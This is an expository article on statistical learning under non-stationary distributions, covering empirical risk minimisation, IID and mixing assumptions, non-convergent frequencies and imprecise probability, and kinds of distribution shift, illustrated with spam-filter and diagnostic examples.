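# Learning under non-stationary distributions

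## What does risk minimisation assume about the world?

Learning under non-stationary distributions is the part of machine learning and statistics that deals with prediction when the process producing the data may change over time. It grew out of statistical learning theory, a larger body of work about environments that stay the same. That theory began in Russia in the 1960s and became widely popular in the 1990s with the support vector machine, an algorithm for sorting objects into classes (von Luxburg and Schölkopf, *Statistical Learning Theory*, 2008). Its basic method is to choose the predictor that would have worked best on the data seen so far, which is sound only under certain assumptions about where the data come from.

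### Loss, risk and a spam filter

A spam filter labels each email "spam" or "legitimate". It is a *predictor*, a function $f$ from inputs to outputs. The filter's designer limits the learner to a *hypothesis class* $\mathcal{F}$, the set of predictors it may choose from. In a very simple class, every predictor scores messages for suspicious wording in the same way and flags those whose score exceeds a threshold. Each possible threshold gives one predictor in the class.

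The *loss* measures how bad one prediction was on one data point, here a message $x$ together with its true label $y$. The simplest choice is the 0–1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one. Designers can also assign different losses to different mistakes. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf give the example of spam, where a user can delete a junk message that gets through but may lose important information if the filter removes a legitimate one. So a designer might assign a loss of 1 to the first mistake and 10 to the second.

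Now hold one filter fixed and let the mail come in. Its losses vary from message to message, and the distribution of those losses is the filter's *loss distribution*. Suppose that 2% of all messages are spam that the filter lets through and 1% are legitimate messages that it blocks. With charges of 1 and 10, the loss is 0 with probability 0.97, 1 with probability 0.02 and 10 with probability 0.01. The *risk* is the mean of this distribution, $0.02 \times 1 + 0.01 \times 10 = 0.12$. Under the 0–1 loss the risk of the same filter is 0.03, which is simply its error rate. In general, for data points $z = (x, y)$ that follow a distribution $P$,

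$$R_P(f) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim P}\,[\ell(f, z)].$$

The loss distribution depends on both the filter and the stream of mail, so the same filter has a different loss distribution and risk in another company's mailboxes.

Nobody can compute $R_P(f)$ directly, because nobody knows $P$. What the learner has is a set of $n$ past messages with their labels, and on those it can compute the average loss,

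$$\hat{R}_n(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f, z_i).$$

*Empirical risk minimisation* (ERM) chooses the predictor in $\mathcal{F}$ with the lowest average loss on the training data. The principle is very general. In *Principles of Risk Minimization for Learning Theory*, Vapnik points out that the classical methods of least squares and maximum likelihood are both instances of it.

Vapnik also assumes that inputs are drawn independently from a "fixed but unknown" distribution, and that labels follow a conditional distribution that is also fixed. Such data are *independent and identically distributed*, or IID. The theory requires only that the draws be independent and that the distribution not change. As von Luxburg and Schölkopf stress, $P$ can have any shape, and the labels can be noisy, since people make mistakes when they sort mail into "spam" and "not spam".

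### Why the past is a good guide under IID data

Take first a single filter that somebody chose before looking at the data. Its losses on $n$ IID messages are $n$ independent draws from one loss distribution, so by the law of large numbers their average converges to the mean of that distribution, which is the risk. Hoeffding's inequality says how fast. For losses between 0 and 1,

$$\Pr\left(|\hat{R}_n(f) - R_P(f)| \ge \varepsilon\right) \le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}.$$

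Suppose we want to know the filter's error rate to within 0.05, with 95% confidence. Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 and solving gives $n = \ln(40)/(2 \times 0.05^2) \approx 737.8$, so 738 labelled messages are enough. This number does not depend on how sophisticated the filter is or how much mail there is in the world. Halving the tolerance to 0.025 quadruples the number of messages needed, to 2,952.

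ERM chooses its filter after seeing the training data, which complicates the argument. Suppose a filter stores every training message with its label and lets through everything it has not seen before. Its average loss on the past is zero, so ERM would select it, and it would then let in every new piece of spam. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf give a similar example, in which the memorising rule makes no mistakes on the training points but errs on half of all new ones, no better than guessing. The law of large numbers still holds for each individual rule, but if the class is rich enough to contain the memorising rules, a learner that chooses after seeing the data can always find one whose average loss on that data is far below its expected loss on new data.

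ERM needs *uniform convergence*, which means that, with high probability, the averages of all predictors in the class are simultaneously close to their risks. For a finite class, this requires surprisingly little extra data. The chance that at least one of $m$ averages is off by $\varepsilon$ is at most the sum of the individual chances, which is at most $2m e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. At the same tolerance and confidence as before, 1,000 candidate filters require 2,120 messages and a million require 3,501.

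Counting predictors does not work for infinite classes, so the usual substitute is the *Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension*, the largest number of points on which the class can produce every possible pattern of labels. The threshold filters have VC dimension 1, because no threshold can flag the lower-scoring of two messages and pass the higher-scoring one. The class of all functions, which includes the memorisers, has infinite VC dimension. For binary classification with IID data and the 0–1 loss, uniform convergence holds exactly when the VC dimension is finite. Dawid and Tewari (2020), in *On Learnability under General Stochastic Processes*, restate the classical theorem for this setting: if any learning rule can approach the best predictor in the class whatever $P$ is, then ERM can too.

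The rest takes one line. Let $\hat{f}$ be the filter that ERM picks, let $f^*$ be the filter in the class with the lowest risk, and suppose that every average lies within $\varepsilon$ of its risk. Then

$$R_P(\hat{f}) \;\le\; \hat{R}_n(\hat{f}) + \varepsilon \;\le\; \hat{R}_n(f^*) + \varepsilon \;\le\; R_P(f^*) + 2\varepsilon.$$

The outer inequalities follow from uniform convergence. The middle one holds because $\hat{f}$ was chosen to have the lowest average. So the filter that was best on past messages is nearly the best on future ones, to within 10 percentage points with 1,000 candidates and 2,120 messages. That figure is a worst case over all distributions, and von Luxburg and Schölkopf concede that such bounds are often loose.

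### Estimation error and approximation error

Being close to the best filter in the class is worth little if the whole class is poor. *Excess risk* is the risk of the chosen predictor minus the lowest risk that any predictor could attain, and it splits into two parts:

$$R_P(\hat{f}) - R_P^{\min} = \underbrace{R_P(\hat{f}) - R_P(f^*)}_{\text{estimation error}} + \underbrace{R_P(f^*) - R_P^{\min}}_{\text{approximation error}}.$$

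The lowest attainable risk is usually above zero, since one reader wants the newsletter that another reports as junk. Suppose the lowest attainable risk is 2%, the best threshold filter errs on 5% of messages, and ERM picks a filter that errs on 6%. The excess risk is then 4 percentage points, of which 1 is estimation error and 3 are approximation error. More data reduces only the estimation error. A richer class reduces the approximation error but tends to increase the estimation error, because it contains more predictors whose average loss on the training data could be misleading.

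Vapnik's paper illustrates this trade-off with an experiment on recognising postal digits, using 9,709 training examples. A five-layer neural network trained by plain ERM misclassified 5.1% of the test digits. With the same architecture, methods that also limited the capacity of the class reduced the error to 4.1% and 3.95%. For IID data, the two errors being traded off make up the entire excess risk. A drifting distribution adds a third, which depends on how far back the learner's training data goes.

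### Dependent data under a fixed law

IID data must be independent and identically distributed, and these two conditions fail in very different ways. Spam, for example, arrives in campaigns. Ten near-identical messages in a minute make an eleventh more likely, so the messages are not independent. The probability law that generates the stream may still be constant over time. A process is *stationary* if shifting the clock leaves its joint distribution unchanged, so any run of consecutive messages has the same distribution whether one starts counting today or in a year. Every IID sequence is stationary, and a stream with campaigns can be too, provided that the probabilities of campaigns starting, growing and dying out don't change over time.

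Such data remain learnable. Adams and Nobel (2010), in *Uniform convergence of Vapnik-Chervonenkis classes under ergodic sampling*, proved that finite VC dimension gives uniform convergence for every stationary ergodic process, at least for countable classes. *Ergodic* means, roughly, that the present and the future become independent on average as the gap between them grows. The chain of inequalities above then holds in the limit. However, convergence under ergodicity alone can be arbitrarily slow, so there is no counterpart to the figure of 738.

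To recover rates, theorists add a *mixing* condition, which bounds how strongly events a given distance apart can depend on each other. Hanneke and Yang (2015), in *Statistical Learning under Nonstationary Mixing Processes*, use this condition by keeping only every $k$-th data point, so that the remaining points are almost independent. If a gap of twenty messages made the dependence negligible, getting 738 usable messages would require nearly 15,000 in total. This sort of dependence makes data less informative but does not change the target, and Dawid and Tewari remark that the theory of stationary mixing processes largely resembles the IID theory.

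Even in a stationary stream, the distribution of the next message *given the recent ones* keeps changing, for example during a campaign, so a filter with low long-run risk can have a high risk in the next minute. "The risk at time $t$" can mean two things. Hanneke and Yang measure it under the unconditional distribution of that data point, while Mohri and Kuznetsov, in *Theory and Algorithms for Forecasting Non-Stationary Time Series*, condition on everything observed so far. Mohri and Kuznetsov are also sceptical of assuming stationarity and mixing. These assumptions often fail, for instance wherever there is a trend, and in their view cannot be tested. That last objection seems hard to answer, because a forecaster usually has only a single finite history.

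### Independent data under a moving law

In the opposite case, the messages are independent, but the message at time $t$ comes from its own distribution $P_t$. We write $R_t(f)$ for the risk under $P_t$. A *distribution shift* is any difference between the distribution of the data a model learns from and that of the data it predicts on. Shift that continues over time is called *drift*.

Much of the IID argument survives. Hoeffding's inequality, as MathWorld's *Hoeffding Inequality* states it, requires bounded independent variables and says nothing about their being identically distributed. Hanneke and Yang note that the uniform version needs only independence as well. The averages therefore still converge on something, uniformly over the class, and with 738 messages the average loss of a fixed filter is still within 0.05 of its target at 95% confidence. The target, however, is now

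$$\bar{R}_n(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} R_t(f),$$

the risk under an equal mixture of all the past distributions. ERM does its job and finds a filter that is nearly the best for that mixture. The user wants a low $R_{n+1}$, the risk under the distribution of the next message.

Let $\Delta$ be the largest gap between $\bar{R}_n(f)$ and $R_{n+1}(f)$ over all filters in the class, and let $f^*$ now be the best filter for the next message. The chain becomes

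$$R_{n+1}(\hat{f}) \;\le\; R_{n+1}(f^*) + 2\varepsilon + 2\Delta.$$

The gap $\Delta$ enters twice because past data can make the chosen filter $\hat{f}$ look better than it now is, and the filter that would now be best, $f^*$, look worse. These correspond to the two steps of the old chain that fail. The first inequality passed from the average of $\hat{f}$ to its future risk, and the last did the same for $f^*$. Collecting more data shrinks $\varepsilon$ but need not shrink $\Delta$.

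Suppose ERM must choose between two spam filters using 10,000 past messages. Filter A errs on 2% of the first 9,000 messages, but on 20% of the last 1,000, after spammers change their wording. Filter B errs on 8% throughout. The mixture risk of A is $0.9 \times 2\% + 0.1 \times 20\% = 3.8\%$, against 8% for B. With this much data, both averages lie within 1.5 points of those values at 95% confidence, so ERM almost certainly picks A. If the new wording persists, A has a 20% chance of getting the next message wrong, compared with 8% for B. Ten times as much data in the same proportions would only make ERM more certain to pick A.

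The problem can arise without any change over time. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf describe drug discovery, where testing a compound is so expensive that chemists select by hand which ones to test, so the labelled compounds do not represent the rest. The distribution of the labelled data can still stay fixed in this case while the learner gathers more. When $P_t$ keeps changing, however, $\bar{R}_n(f)$ changes too, and for some processes it never converges, however large $n$ becomes.

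## When is there no stable loss distribution to minimise over?

The average past risk $\bar{R}_n(f)$ is a sensible target for ERM only if it converges as $n$ grows. Under a fixed distribution it is constant, because every $R_t(f)$ is the same. If the distribution changes, the average may still converge, but it may also oscillate indefinitely, in which case there is no long-run risk for ERM to minimise.

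### Change that averages out

Suppose a spam filter errs on 2% of messages on weekdays and 9% at weekends, and the same amount of mail arrives every day. Its risk changes twice a week, but its average loss converges to $(5 \times 2\% + 2 \times 9\%)/7 = 4\%$. *Data Models With Two Manifestations of Imprecision* (Fröhlich and Williamson, 2024) gives a similar example with two coins that land heads with probability 1/3 and 2/3. Tossed alternately, they give heads half the time in the long run. In cases like these, ERM still has a definite target, which is the single predictor with the lowest long-run average loss. The spam filter chosen this way may not be the best one on a Saturday, and a learner that took account of the day might beat it.

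A single lasting change also averages out, though slowly. In the earlier example, the spammers' new wording raised filter A's error rate from 2% to 20% after 9,000 messages, while filter B's stayed at 8%. By then, A had made about 180 errors and B about 720. From then on, A makes 12 more errors than B per hundred messages, so ERM switches to B after about 4,500 more messages. If the old wording had lasted ten times as long, the switch would have taken ten times as long.

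The longer the record, the more new data it takes to shift the average. If an average already includes $n$ losses between 0 and 1, one more such loss can move it by at most $1/(n+1)$, so a disturbance of fixed length matters less as the record grows. For the average to oscillate forever without converging, each phase must last for at least some fixed fraction of the time before it.

### Blocks of doubling length

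A simple stream with no stable loss distribution has no inputs, only labels. They come in blocks of length 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, alternating between all 0s and all 1s, starting with 0s. Each block is one label longer than all the earlier blocks combined, so the average label keeps swinging back and forth and never converges.

The average loss of the predictor "always 0" is the share of 1s so far. In the first 1,023 labels, the blocks of 1s have lengths 2, 8, 32, 128 and 512, which add up to 682, or exactly two-thirds of the labels. The next 1,024 labels are all 0s, so the share falls to 682 out of 2,047, almost exactly one-third. The next block of 1s brings it back to two-thirds. The average loss of "always 0" swings between about 1/3 and 2/3 for ever, and so does that of "always 1", which is always 1 minus the loss of "always 0".

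ERM over these two predictors predicts whichever label has been more common so far. At the start of a block of length $L$, the previous block's label makes up about two-thirds of the labels seen so far, so it leads by roughly $L/3$. ERM therefore predicts the wrong label for about the first third of the block, until the new label catches up, and is right for the rest. At the start of the block, it has made about $L/3$ errors in $L$ predictions, an error rate of 1/3. A third of the way through, it has made about $2L/3$ errors in $4L/3$ predictions, an error rate of 1/2. By the end of the block, the rate is back to about 1/3.

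A third learner repeats the last label. It errs only when a new block begins, about $\log_2 T$ times in $T$ steps, or 19 times in the first million. The table gives each method's total errors and error rate, assuming that ERM breaks ties in favour of 0 and the third learner's first guess is 0.

| Labels so far | "Always 0" | ERM | Repeat the last label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,023 | 682 (66.7%) | 346 (33.8%) | 9 (0.9%) |
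| 1,364 | 682 (50.0%) | 687 (50.4%) | 10 (0.7%) |
| 2,047 | 682 (33.3%) | 687 (33.6%) | 10 (0.5%) |
| 2,730 | 1,365 (50.0%) | 1,370 (50.2%) | 11 (0.4%) |
| 4,095 | 2,730 (66.7%) | 1,371 (33.5%) | 11 (0.3%) |

ERM does about as well here as the better of the two constants in hindsight, even though the better constant keeps changing. It does far worse than the simple rule of repeating the last label, whose average loss converges to zero although the stream's label frequencies never converge. Stability therefore depends on both the predictor and the stream. The constants have no stable loss distribution on this stream, so if the class contains only constants, ERM has no stable long-run loss to minimise.

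The frequency of heads can also fail to converge when the flips are random. Fröhlich and Williamson give a second example, taken from Cozman and Chrisman, that uses two coins. In every stretch from flip $2^k$ to flip $2^{k+1}$, the first half of the flips use a coin with a 1/3 chance of heads, and the second half use a coin with a 2/3 chance. At the end of each stretch, about half of all flips so far have come up heads. At the midpoint, the share is about $(1/2 + 1/6)/(3/2) = 4/9$. With probability 1, the frequency of heads keeps swinging between 4/9 and 1/2 forever.

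### A range of risks instead of one number

*Towards a Strictly Frequentist Theory of Imprecise Probability* (Fröhlich, Derr and Williamson, 2023) gives a theory of what to use in place of the missing limit. It starts from the data sequence itself and assumes no probability law behind it. This approach follows Richard von Mises, who in 1919 defined the probability of an event as the limit of its relative frequency in an infinite sequence. The 2023 theory drops his requirement that the limit exist.

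Their basic tool is the *cluster point*, a value to which a sequence keeps returning, arbitrarily closely and infinitely often. If a running average converges, its limit is its only cluster point. In the doubling-block sequence, every number from 1/3 to 2/3 is a cluster point of the share of 1s, because the share passes through the whole interval on each swing and its steps get ever smaller. For a predictor with bounded loss, the largest and smallest cluster points of its average loss are

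$$\overline{R}(f) = \limsup_{n \to \infty} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f, z_i), \qquad \underline{R}(f) = \liminf_{n \to \infty} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f, z_i).$$

These are the *upper* and *lower expectation* of the loss. They are equal when the average converges, and otherwise they are the ends of a range of risks. Fröhlich and colleagues prove that the same two numbers can be found another way. With finitely many possible outcomes, each cluster point of the relative frequencies is a probability distribution, and the two numbers are the predictor's largest and smallest expected losses under these distributions. The same set of distributions therefore gives the range for every predictor.

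The upper expectation of a sum never exceeds the sum of the upper expectations but, unlike an ordinary expectation, it can be smaller. On the doubling-block sequence, exactly one of "always 0" and "always 1" is wrong at each step, so their combined loss is always 1. Yet each has an upper expectation of 2/3, and these sum to 4/3. The sum is larger because the two worst cases never occur at the same time. The first of these facts, that the upper expectation of a sum never exceeds the sum, combines with two milder properties to make the upper expectation a *coherent upper prevision*. Walley developed that concept in 1991 to describe people whose beliefs are too vague for a single probability. For him, it is the lowest payment at which someone would agree to take on an uncertain loss.

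Fröhlich and colleagues also prove the converse, that for any coherent upper prevision on finitely many outcomes, one can construct a sequence that has it. So the same mathematics describes both a person who puts the chance of rain between 20% and 40% and a sequence in which the frequency of rain never settles.

The theory extends to conditional frequencies, which can converge even when the overall frequencies do not. In the doubling-block sequence, the share of 1s converges to 1 among the steps that follow a 1 and to 0 among those that follow a 0. Fröhlich and colleagues show that one can find the conditional range by conditioning each distribution in the set separately, provided the lower probability of the condition is above zero. For this sequence, all the distributions agree once the previous label is known, so the range shrinks to a point.

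Without such a condition, ranges do not by themselves determine which predictor to choose. "Always 0" and "always 1" have the same range, and when two ranges overlap, it is unclear which predictor is better. Minimising worst-case risk, by choosing the predictor with the lowest upper expectation, is a further decision about how cautious to be.

### Do real frequencies fail to settle?

The law of large numbers does not rule out averages that fail to converge, because it assumes that the data are IID, or something close to it. Under that assumption, sequences with convergent averages have probability 1. Fröhlich and colleagues point out that this probability comes from the assumed probability law, and that a different one may give the same sequences probability 0. The theorem therefore gives anyone who doubts the assumption no reason to expect convergence.

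As evidence against stable relative frequencies, Fröhlich and Williamson cite Gorban's 2017 book, which collects physical measurements whose relative frequencies keep fluctuating even over very long periods of observation. They also cite studies from climate science. In these examples, the averages had not settled when observation ended. This does not show that they never will, and no finite record could, because any finite record (the first thousand labels of a stream, for example) is compatible with every possible limit and with there being no limit.

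Fröhlich and colleagues accept this point and treat both convergence and divergence as idealisations, the first of frequencies that are roughly stable and the second of frequencies that are not. That seems fair, but as they recognise, it leaves their theory without any method for finite data. They expect that method to come from assumptions about randomness, such as which subsequences share the same frequencies.

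An older proposal for estimating *lower probability*, the smallest probability that a set of distributions gives to an event, shows the difficulty. The survey *Statistical inference with belief functions* (2026) describes Walley and Fine's 1982 suggestion to estimate it by the lowest relative frequency seen between some step $k(n)$ and the present step $n$, where $k(n)$ grows without limit. This works well on the doubling-block sequence. With $k(n) = \sqrt{n}$, the period from $k(n)$ to $n$ eventually contains many full swings, and the lowest share of 1s in it approaches 1/3. But for any choice of $k$, there is a sequence whose blocks grow so fast that the whole period repeatedly falls inside one block, and then the estimate is far too high. Walley and Fine proved that, within their own model, the lower probability of a miss becomes negligible beside that of a hit. This is not very reassuring,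 because a small lower probability means only that some distribution in the set makes a miss unlikely, and another may make it likely. Fröhlich and Williamson report a negative result of their own about this estimator, although they do not think it warrants pessimism.

### Data from a set of probabilities

Fröhlich and Williamson reintroduce probability to get closer to ordinary statistics. In their basic model, the data points are independent, and each point's distribution comes from a fixed set $\mathcal{M}$, in any order. This is the moving law $P_t$ of the previous section, restricted to $\mathcal{M}$. The set can represent real variation in the distribution rather than ignorance about it. *Foundations of Reliable Inference* (2026) also distinguishes a distribution that varies over time from a fixed but imperfectly estimated one. If the variation is real, learning more about $\mathcal{M}$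 does not shrink it to a single distribution.

Their main theorem describes exactly which long-run behaviour is possible when there are finitely many outcomes. Some sequence of distributions from $\mathcal{M}$ makes $\mathcal{N}$ the set of cluster points of the relative frequencies, with probability 1, if and only if $\mathcal{N}$ is non-empty, closed, connected, and contained in the closed convex hull of $\mathcal{M}$, which is the set of all mixtures of its members and their limits. With the two coins, the mixtures are all probabilities of heads from 1/3 to 2/3. A suitable schedule can therefore make the frequency of heads converge to any number in that interval, or move back and forth forever across any closed interval within it. The frequency cannot keep alternating between two values while skipping those in between, because the steps of a running average shrink towards zero.

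The theorem separates two properties that IID data always have together. The first is that frequencies converge. The second is that any subsequence picked out by a rule fixed in advance, such as taking only the odd-numbered flips, has the same frequencies as the whole sequence. When the coins alternate, the first property holds but the second fails. On the schedule of growing stretches, both fail. If the distributions $P_t$ in a stream of this type converge, the frequencies must converge too, so the frequencies can keep swinging only if the distributions never converge.

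An upper expectation bounds the average loss over a long future, but it need not bound the risk of the next prediction. On the schedule with growing stretches, frequencies stay between 4/9 and 1/2 in the limit, but the chance of heads on any given flip is 1/3 or 2/3, both outside that range. Fröhlich and Williamson note that a gambler who knew the schedule could win without limit from someone who offered bets based on the range.

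### Do data-generating distributions exist?

Both the moving law and the set of laws assume that each data point has a distribution. In *The Costs of Pretending That There Are Data-Generating Probability Distributions in the Social World*, Höltgen and Williamson (2024; listed for FAccT 2026) deny this for data about people. They accept a fixed distribution as a good idealisation for a casino's wheel, which behaves consistently whatever else one learns about it. They see no comparable reason to believe in a fixed probability that a given sort of person will commit a crime or repay a loan.

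Höltgen and Williamson argue that if the "true" distribution is defined as the actual frequencies in the whole population, it depends on which population one means. Suppose that a lender's records describe applicants in great detail, and that only three people among millions share a very favourable profile. If two of them default, the true probability of default for that profile is, by this definition, 2/3. One more applicant could change it to 1/2 or 3/4, and counting twenty years of data instead of ten could also change it. A sensible lender would not want to learn such a number, because the goal is to find a general pattern that will hold for future applicants.

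They also trained pairs of models on US census income data, one on data from 2017 and the other on data from 2014 to 2017, and compared their predictions for 2018 in the four largest states. With well-tuned models based on decision trees, about 10% of the predictions differed by at least 10%, while accuracy hardly depended on the choice of years. This shows that a model can be accurate without having found the true probability for each person, but it doesn't show that no such probabilities exist. Someone who believes in a slowly drifting law would also expect different training data to give somewhat different predictions.

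A stronger part of their case is that learning theory can do without a distribution. Take a finite population of $l + k$ labelled data points, use $l$ of them for training, and keep the other $k$ for later, with $k \ge l > 2/\varepsilon$. Let $v(f)$ be the error rate of $f$ on the training points and $u'(f)$ its error rate on the rest. If the class has VC dimension $h$, then

$$\mu\left[\sup_{f \in \mathcal{F}} |u'(f) - v(f)| > \varepsilon\right] < 9\,\frac{(2l)^h}{h!}\, e^{-\varepsilon^2 l/4}.$$

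Here $\mu$ is the proportion, not the probability, of possible training sets of size $l$ for which some predictor's two error rates differ by more than $\varepsilon$. The proof slightly adapts Vapnik's. For the threshold filters, with $h = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, about 25,700 training messages are enough to ensure that in at least 95% of possible training sets, no filter's two error rates differ by more than 0.05.

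The theorem counts every possible training set equally, but this doesn't show that the training set somebody actually has is representative. Höltgen and Williamson are explicit that giving each set the same probability would be an additional assumption. When data arrive over time, the training set is always the earliest part of the population, and it can be very unrepresentative. Suppose the population is the first 2,047 labels of the doubling-block sequence and the training set is the first 1,023. "Always 0" is then wrong on two-thirds of the training labels and on none of the rest. By the theorem's own bound, fewer than one in $10^{35}$ training sets of that size produce a gap above 0.6, and this is one of them. The finite-population framework therefore removes the unobservable distribution but leaves open the substantive question of why the future should resemble the past. Höltgen and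 Williamson would probably agree, since they ask researchers to state in what respect the two populations are similar and to check it.

The distribution is usually defended as a useful fiction. Scientists use many models that nobody believes literally, and this one makes it possible to state error guarantees. Höltgen and Williamson reply that in social settings the fiction misleads people. They quote the Austrian employment service, which defended an algorithm for allocating job training by saying that its predictions followed "the real chances on the labour market". If no such real chances exist, the service has to justify its choice of data, categories and loss function on their merits. This argument is about how people talk about models, so it could succeed even if assuming a distribution caused no mathematical problems.

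Roth and Tolbert, in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (2025), argue that enough data can bring rival models of individual risk into agreement. Höltgen and Williamson object that this assumes an endless supply of new draws from one stable distribution, in which the same kinds of people keep appearing. In practice, the model makes predictions about people who are not in the training data, and someone with a unique profile appears only once.

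Fröhlich and Williamson offer a more modest defence. Williamson is a co-author on both sides of this argument. They put a probability measure over whole sequences but use it only to separate *typical* sequences from those too rare to worry about. The measure need not correspond to any frequency in the world. Höltgen and Williamson, for their part, concede that many languages may be stable enough for assuming a distribution to do no harm, and they do not ask anyone to give up that assumption in general.

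### Only one path

The most serious objection to this scepticism is that we can always posit a probability law over the entire sequence, however irregular the sequence is. For the doubling-block sequence, one such law gives that sequence probability 1 and every other sequence probability 0. Under this law, each label has a definite distribution and each predictor has a definite risk at every step, so a statistician can say that $R_{n+1}(f)$ exists and that the learner should minimise it.

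The objection is correct, but a law that one can posit for any data does not help predict the next data point. Suppose we toss a coin ten times and record the results in order. A law under which every toss is fair gives that record a probability of 1/1,024. A law under which each toss was certain to land as it did gives it a probability of 1, so it fits the data far better. Infinitely many laws of this second kind give the same first ten results but differ on the eleventh, and the record provides no basis for choosing among them.

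We normally learn an unknown distribution by sampling from it repeatedly, as when we toss a coin many times to estimate how often it lands heads. But the law of a whole sequence describes how sequences would vary if the world could be run again from the beginning, and we observe only one run. Likewise, we observe only one data point from the distribution $P_t$ of a single moment. If the draws are independent, we can estimate the average past risk accurately, but not the individual past distributions or $P_{n+1}$.

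In *Strictly Frequentist Imprecise Probability*, an extended version of their theory, Fröhlich, Derr and Williamson (2023) argue that anyone who thinks probabilities are frequencies must explain what the probability of an entire infinite sequence is a frequency of. If the answer is a larger collection of sequences, the same question arises about that collection, and they cite Hájek's complaint that this leads to a regress of "meta-probabilities". Someone who thinks of probability as a degree of belief avoids the regress. On that view, the posited law expresses what the forecaster expects and is only as good as the forecaster's reasons.

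In practice, prediction depends on an assumption that lets different moments on the one path stand in for repetitions. If the process is stationary and ergodic, stretches of data from different times serve as repeated samples. If the distribution drifts slowly, the last few hundred data points are nearly draws from the current one. If it changes according to a fixed rule, the changes serve as the repetitions. For example, a learner on the doubling-block sequence can notice that the next label is nearly always the same as the last. The law over the whole sequence is a convenient way to state such assumptions, and most of the theory of learning under drift uses it this way. A learner can get by with weaker assumptions when changes in the distribution do not affect the ranking of its predictors.

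## What kinds of change are there, and which move the best predictor?

Some changes in the distribution raise the risk of every predictor by the same amount, so the best one stays the best. Others turn a good predictor into a poor one even though the relationship between inputs and labels has not changed. Identifying which part of the distribution has changed helps to tell these cases apart.

### Inputs, classes and labelling rules

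The joint distribution of an input $x$ and its label $y$ at time $t$ factors in two ways:

$$P_t(x, y) = P_t(x)\,P_t(y \mid x) = P_t(y)\,P_t(x \mid y).$$

The first version separates the distribution of inputs from the *labelling rule* $P_t(y \mid x)$, which is the probability of each label for a given input. Because the rule is a probability, it includes any noise in the labels. The second version separates how common each class is from the distribution of inputs within that class.

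In *covariate shift*, the inputs change while the labelling rule stays fixed ("covariate" is a statistical term for an input). *Environment and Distribution Shift*, part of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, gives the example of a classifier that learns to tell cats from dogs in photographs and then has to classify cartoons. The correct label for a cartoon cat is still "cat", but the classifier saw no cartoons in training.

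In *label shift*, the class proportions change while the appearance of each class stays fixed. Disease is the usual example because a disease produces much the same symptoms whether it is rare or common. Suppose 90% of patients with flu have a fever, and 10% of other patients do. When half of a clinic's patients have flu, 90% of the feverish ones have it. When only 5% have flu, 4.5% of all patients have both flu and a fever, and 9.5% have a fever without flu, so only 32% of feverish patients have flu. The best guess about a feverish patient has changed from "flu" to "not flu", even though flu causes fever as often as before. Given the new proportions, a learner can correct its probabilities with Bayes' theorem, as *Shift Happens* (2021) describes.

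In *concept shift*, the labelling rule itself changes. For example, revising the diagnostic criteria for a mental illness can change the label given to the same symptoms. Another example is Google Flu Trends, which estimated the prevalence of flu from Google searches. According to lecture notes from Carnegie Mellon University, it stopped working because the relationship between searching for certain words and having flu had changed. Concept shift can happen without any change in the inputs. If the labels "cat" and "dog" were swapped while the pictures stayed the same, only newly labelled pictures would reveal the change.

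The names vary between authors. Label shift is also called prior probability shift or target shift, and many researchers use "concept drift" for any change over time. In *On the Change of Decision Boundaries and Loss in Learning*, Hinder, Vaquet and colleagues (2022) call a change in the labelling rule "real drift" and a change in the inputs "virtual drift".

### Overlaps and mixtures

The same change can be both covariate shift and label shift. If every picture is clearly a cat or a dog, and the share of cats rises while cats and dogs look the same as before, both definitions apply. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) removes the overlap by reserving "covariate shift" for cases in which the appearance of the classes also changes.

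More often the two assumptions conflict, and unlabelled data may not reveal which is right. Suppose the share of feverish patients at the clinic rises from 14% to 50%, and nobody has tested the new patients for flu. Under label shift, half of the new patients have flu. Under covariate shift, only 16% do, because flu still affects 32% of feverish patients and under 1% of the rest. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) argues that, under its assumptions, data alone cannot distinguish the two kinds of shift. The choice has to be based on knowledge of how the data arise. Dive into Deep Learning recommends assuming covariate shift where the input causes the label, and label shift where the label causes the input, as a disease causes symptoms.

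Several parts of the distribution can also change at once. If a thermometer starts to read two degrees too high, this changes both the readings and the true temperature that a given reading corresponds to. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) argues that such combinations need not be rare, since moving all the inputs in one direction is enough to produce one.

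Experts may disagree about which kind of change occurred in a real case. Dive into Deep Learning describes a start-up that was developing a blood test for a disease of older men. It had samples from patients, but healthy older men were hard to recruit, so it used university students as the healthy group. The textbook calls this extreme covariate shift. But if nearly all the older men in the data were patients, the labelling rule had changed as well, because signs of age in the blood indicated illness in the training data and would not do so among the public.

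### Sudden, gradual and recurring change

Any of these shifts can happen suddenly, gradually or repeatedly. When Apple launched the iPad, advertising models suddenly had to make predictions for a device on which they had no data. The lenses of traffic cameras wear slowly, so each day's images differ only a little from the previous day's. Demand for Santa hats rises every winter and drops sharply after Christmas. A system trained on December's sales may keep recommending them after the drop.

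These patterns determine which old data are useful. After a sudden change, even yesterday's data may mislead. Under gradual change, data become steadily less relevant as they age. When a change recurs, last December's sales can be a better guide to this December's than November's sales. In the doubling-block sequence, the changes are sudden and recurring, and the wait before each one is longer than the last.

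### When only the noise grows

Brock and Nagler (2026), in *Beyond Discrepancy*, analyse a linear regression in which nothing changes except the noise. The label is $y = \beta^{*\top} x$ plus noise that has mean zero and variance $\sigma_t^2$ at time $t$. Under squared loss, a predictor with coefficients $\beta$ has risk

$$R_t(\beta) = \sigma_t^2 + \mathbb{E}\left[\left((\beta - \beta^*)^\top x\right)^2\right].$$

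If the distribution of the inputs is constant, so is the second term. The noise adds the same amount to every predictor's risk, and $\beta^*$ remains the best choice.

They illustrate this with a simulation that has no inputs. The labels are pure noise around zero, with variance $0.12 + 2.6(t/200)^2$ at step $t$, and the predictors are constants. Over 200 steps, the risk of "always 0" rises from 0.12 to 2.72, and that of "always 1" from 1.12 to 3.72. Every predictor's loss distribution changes a great deal, but "always 0" remains the best, and its lead over "always 1" stays exactly 1.

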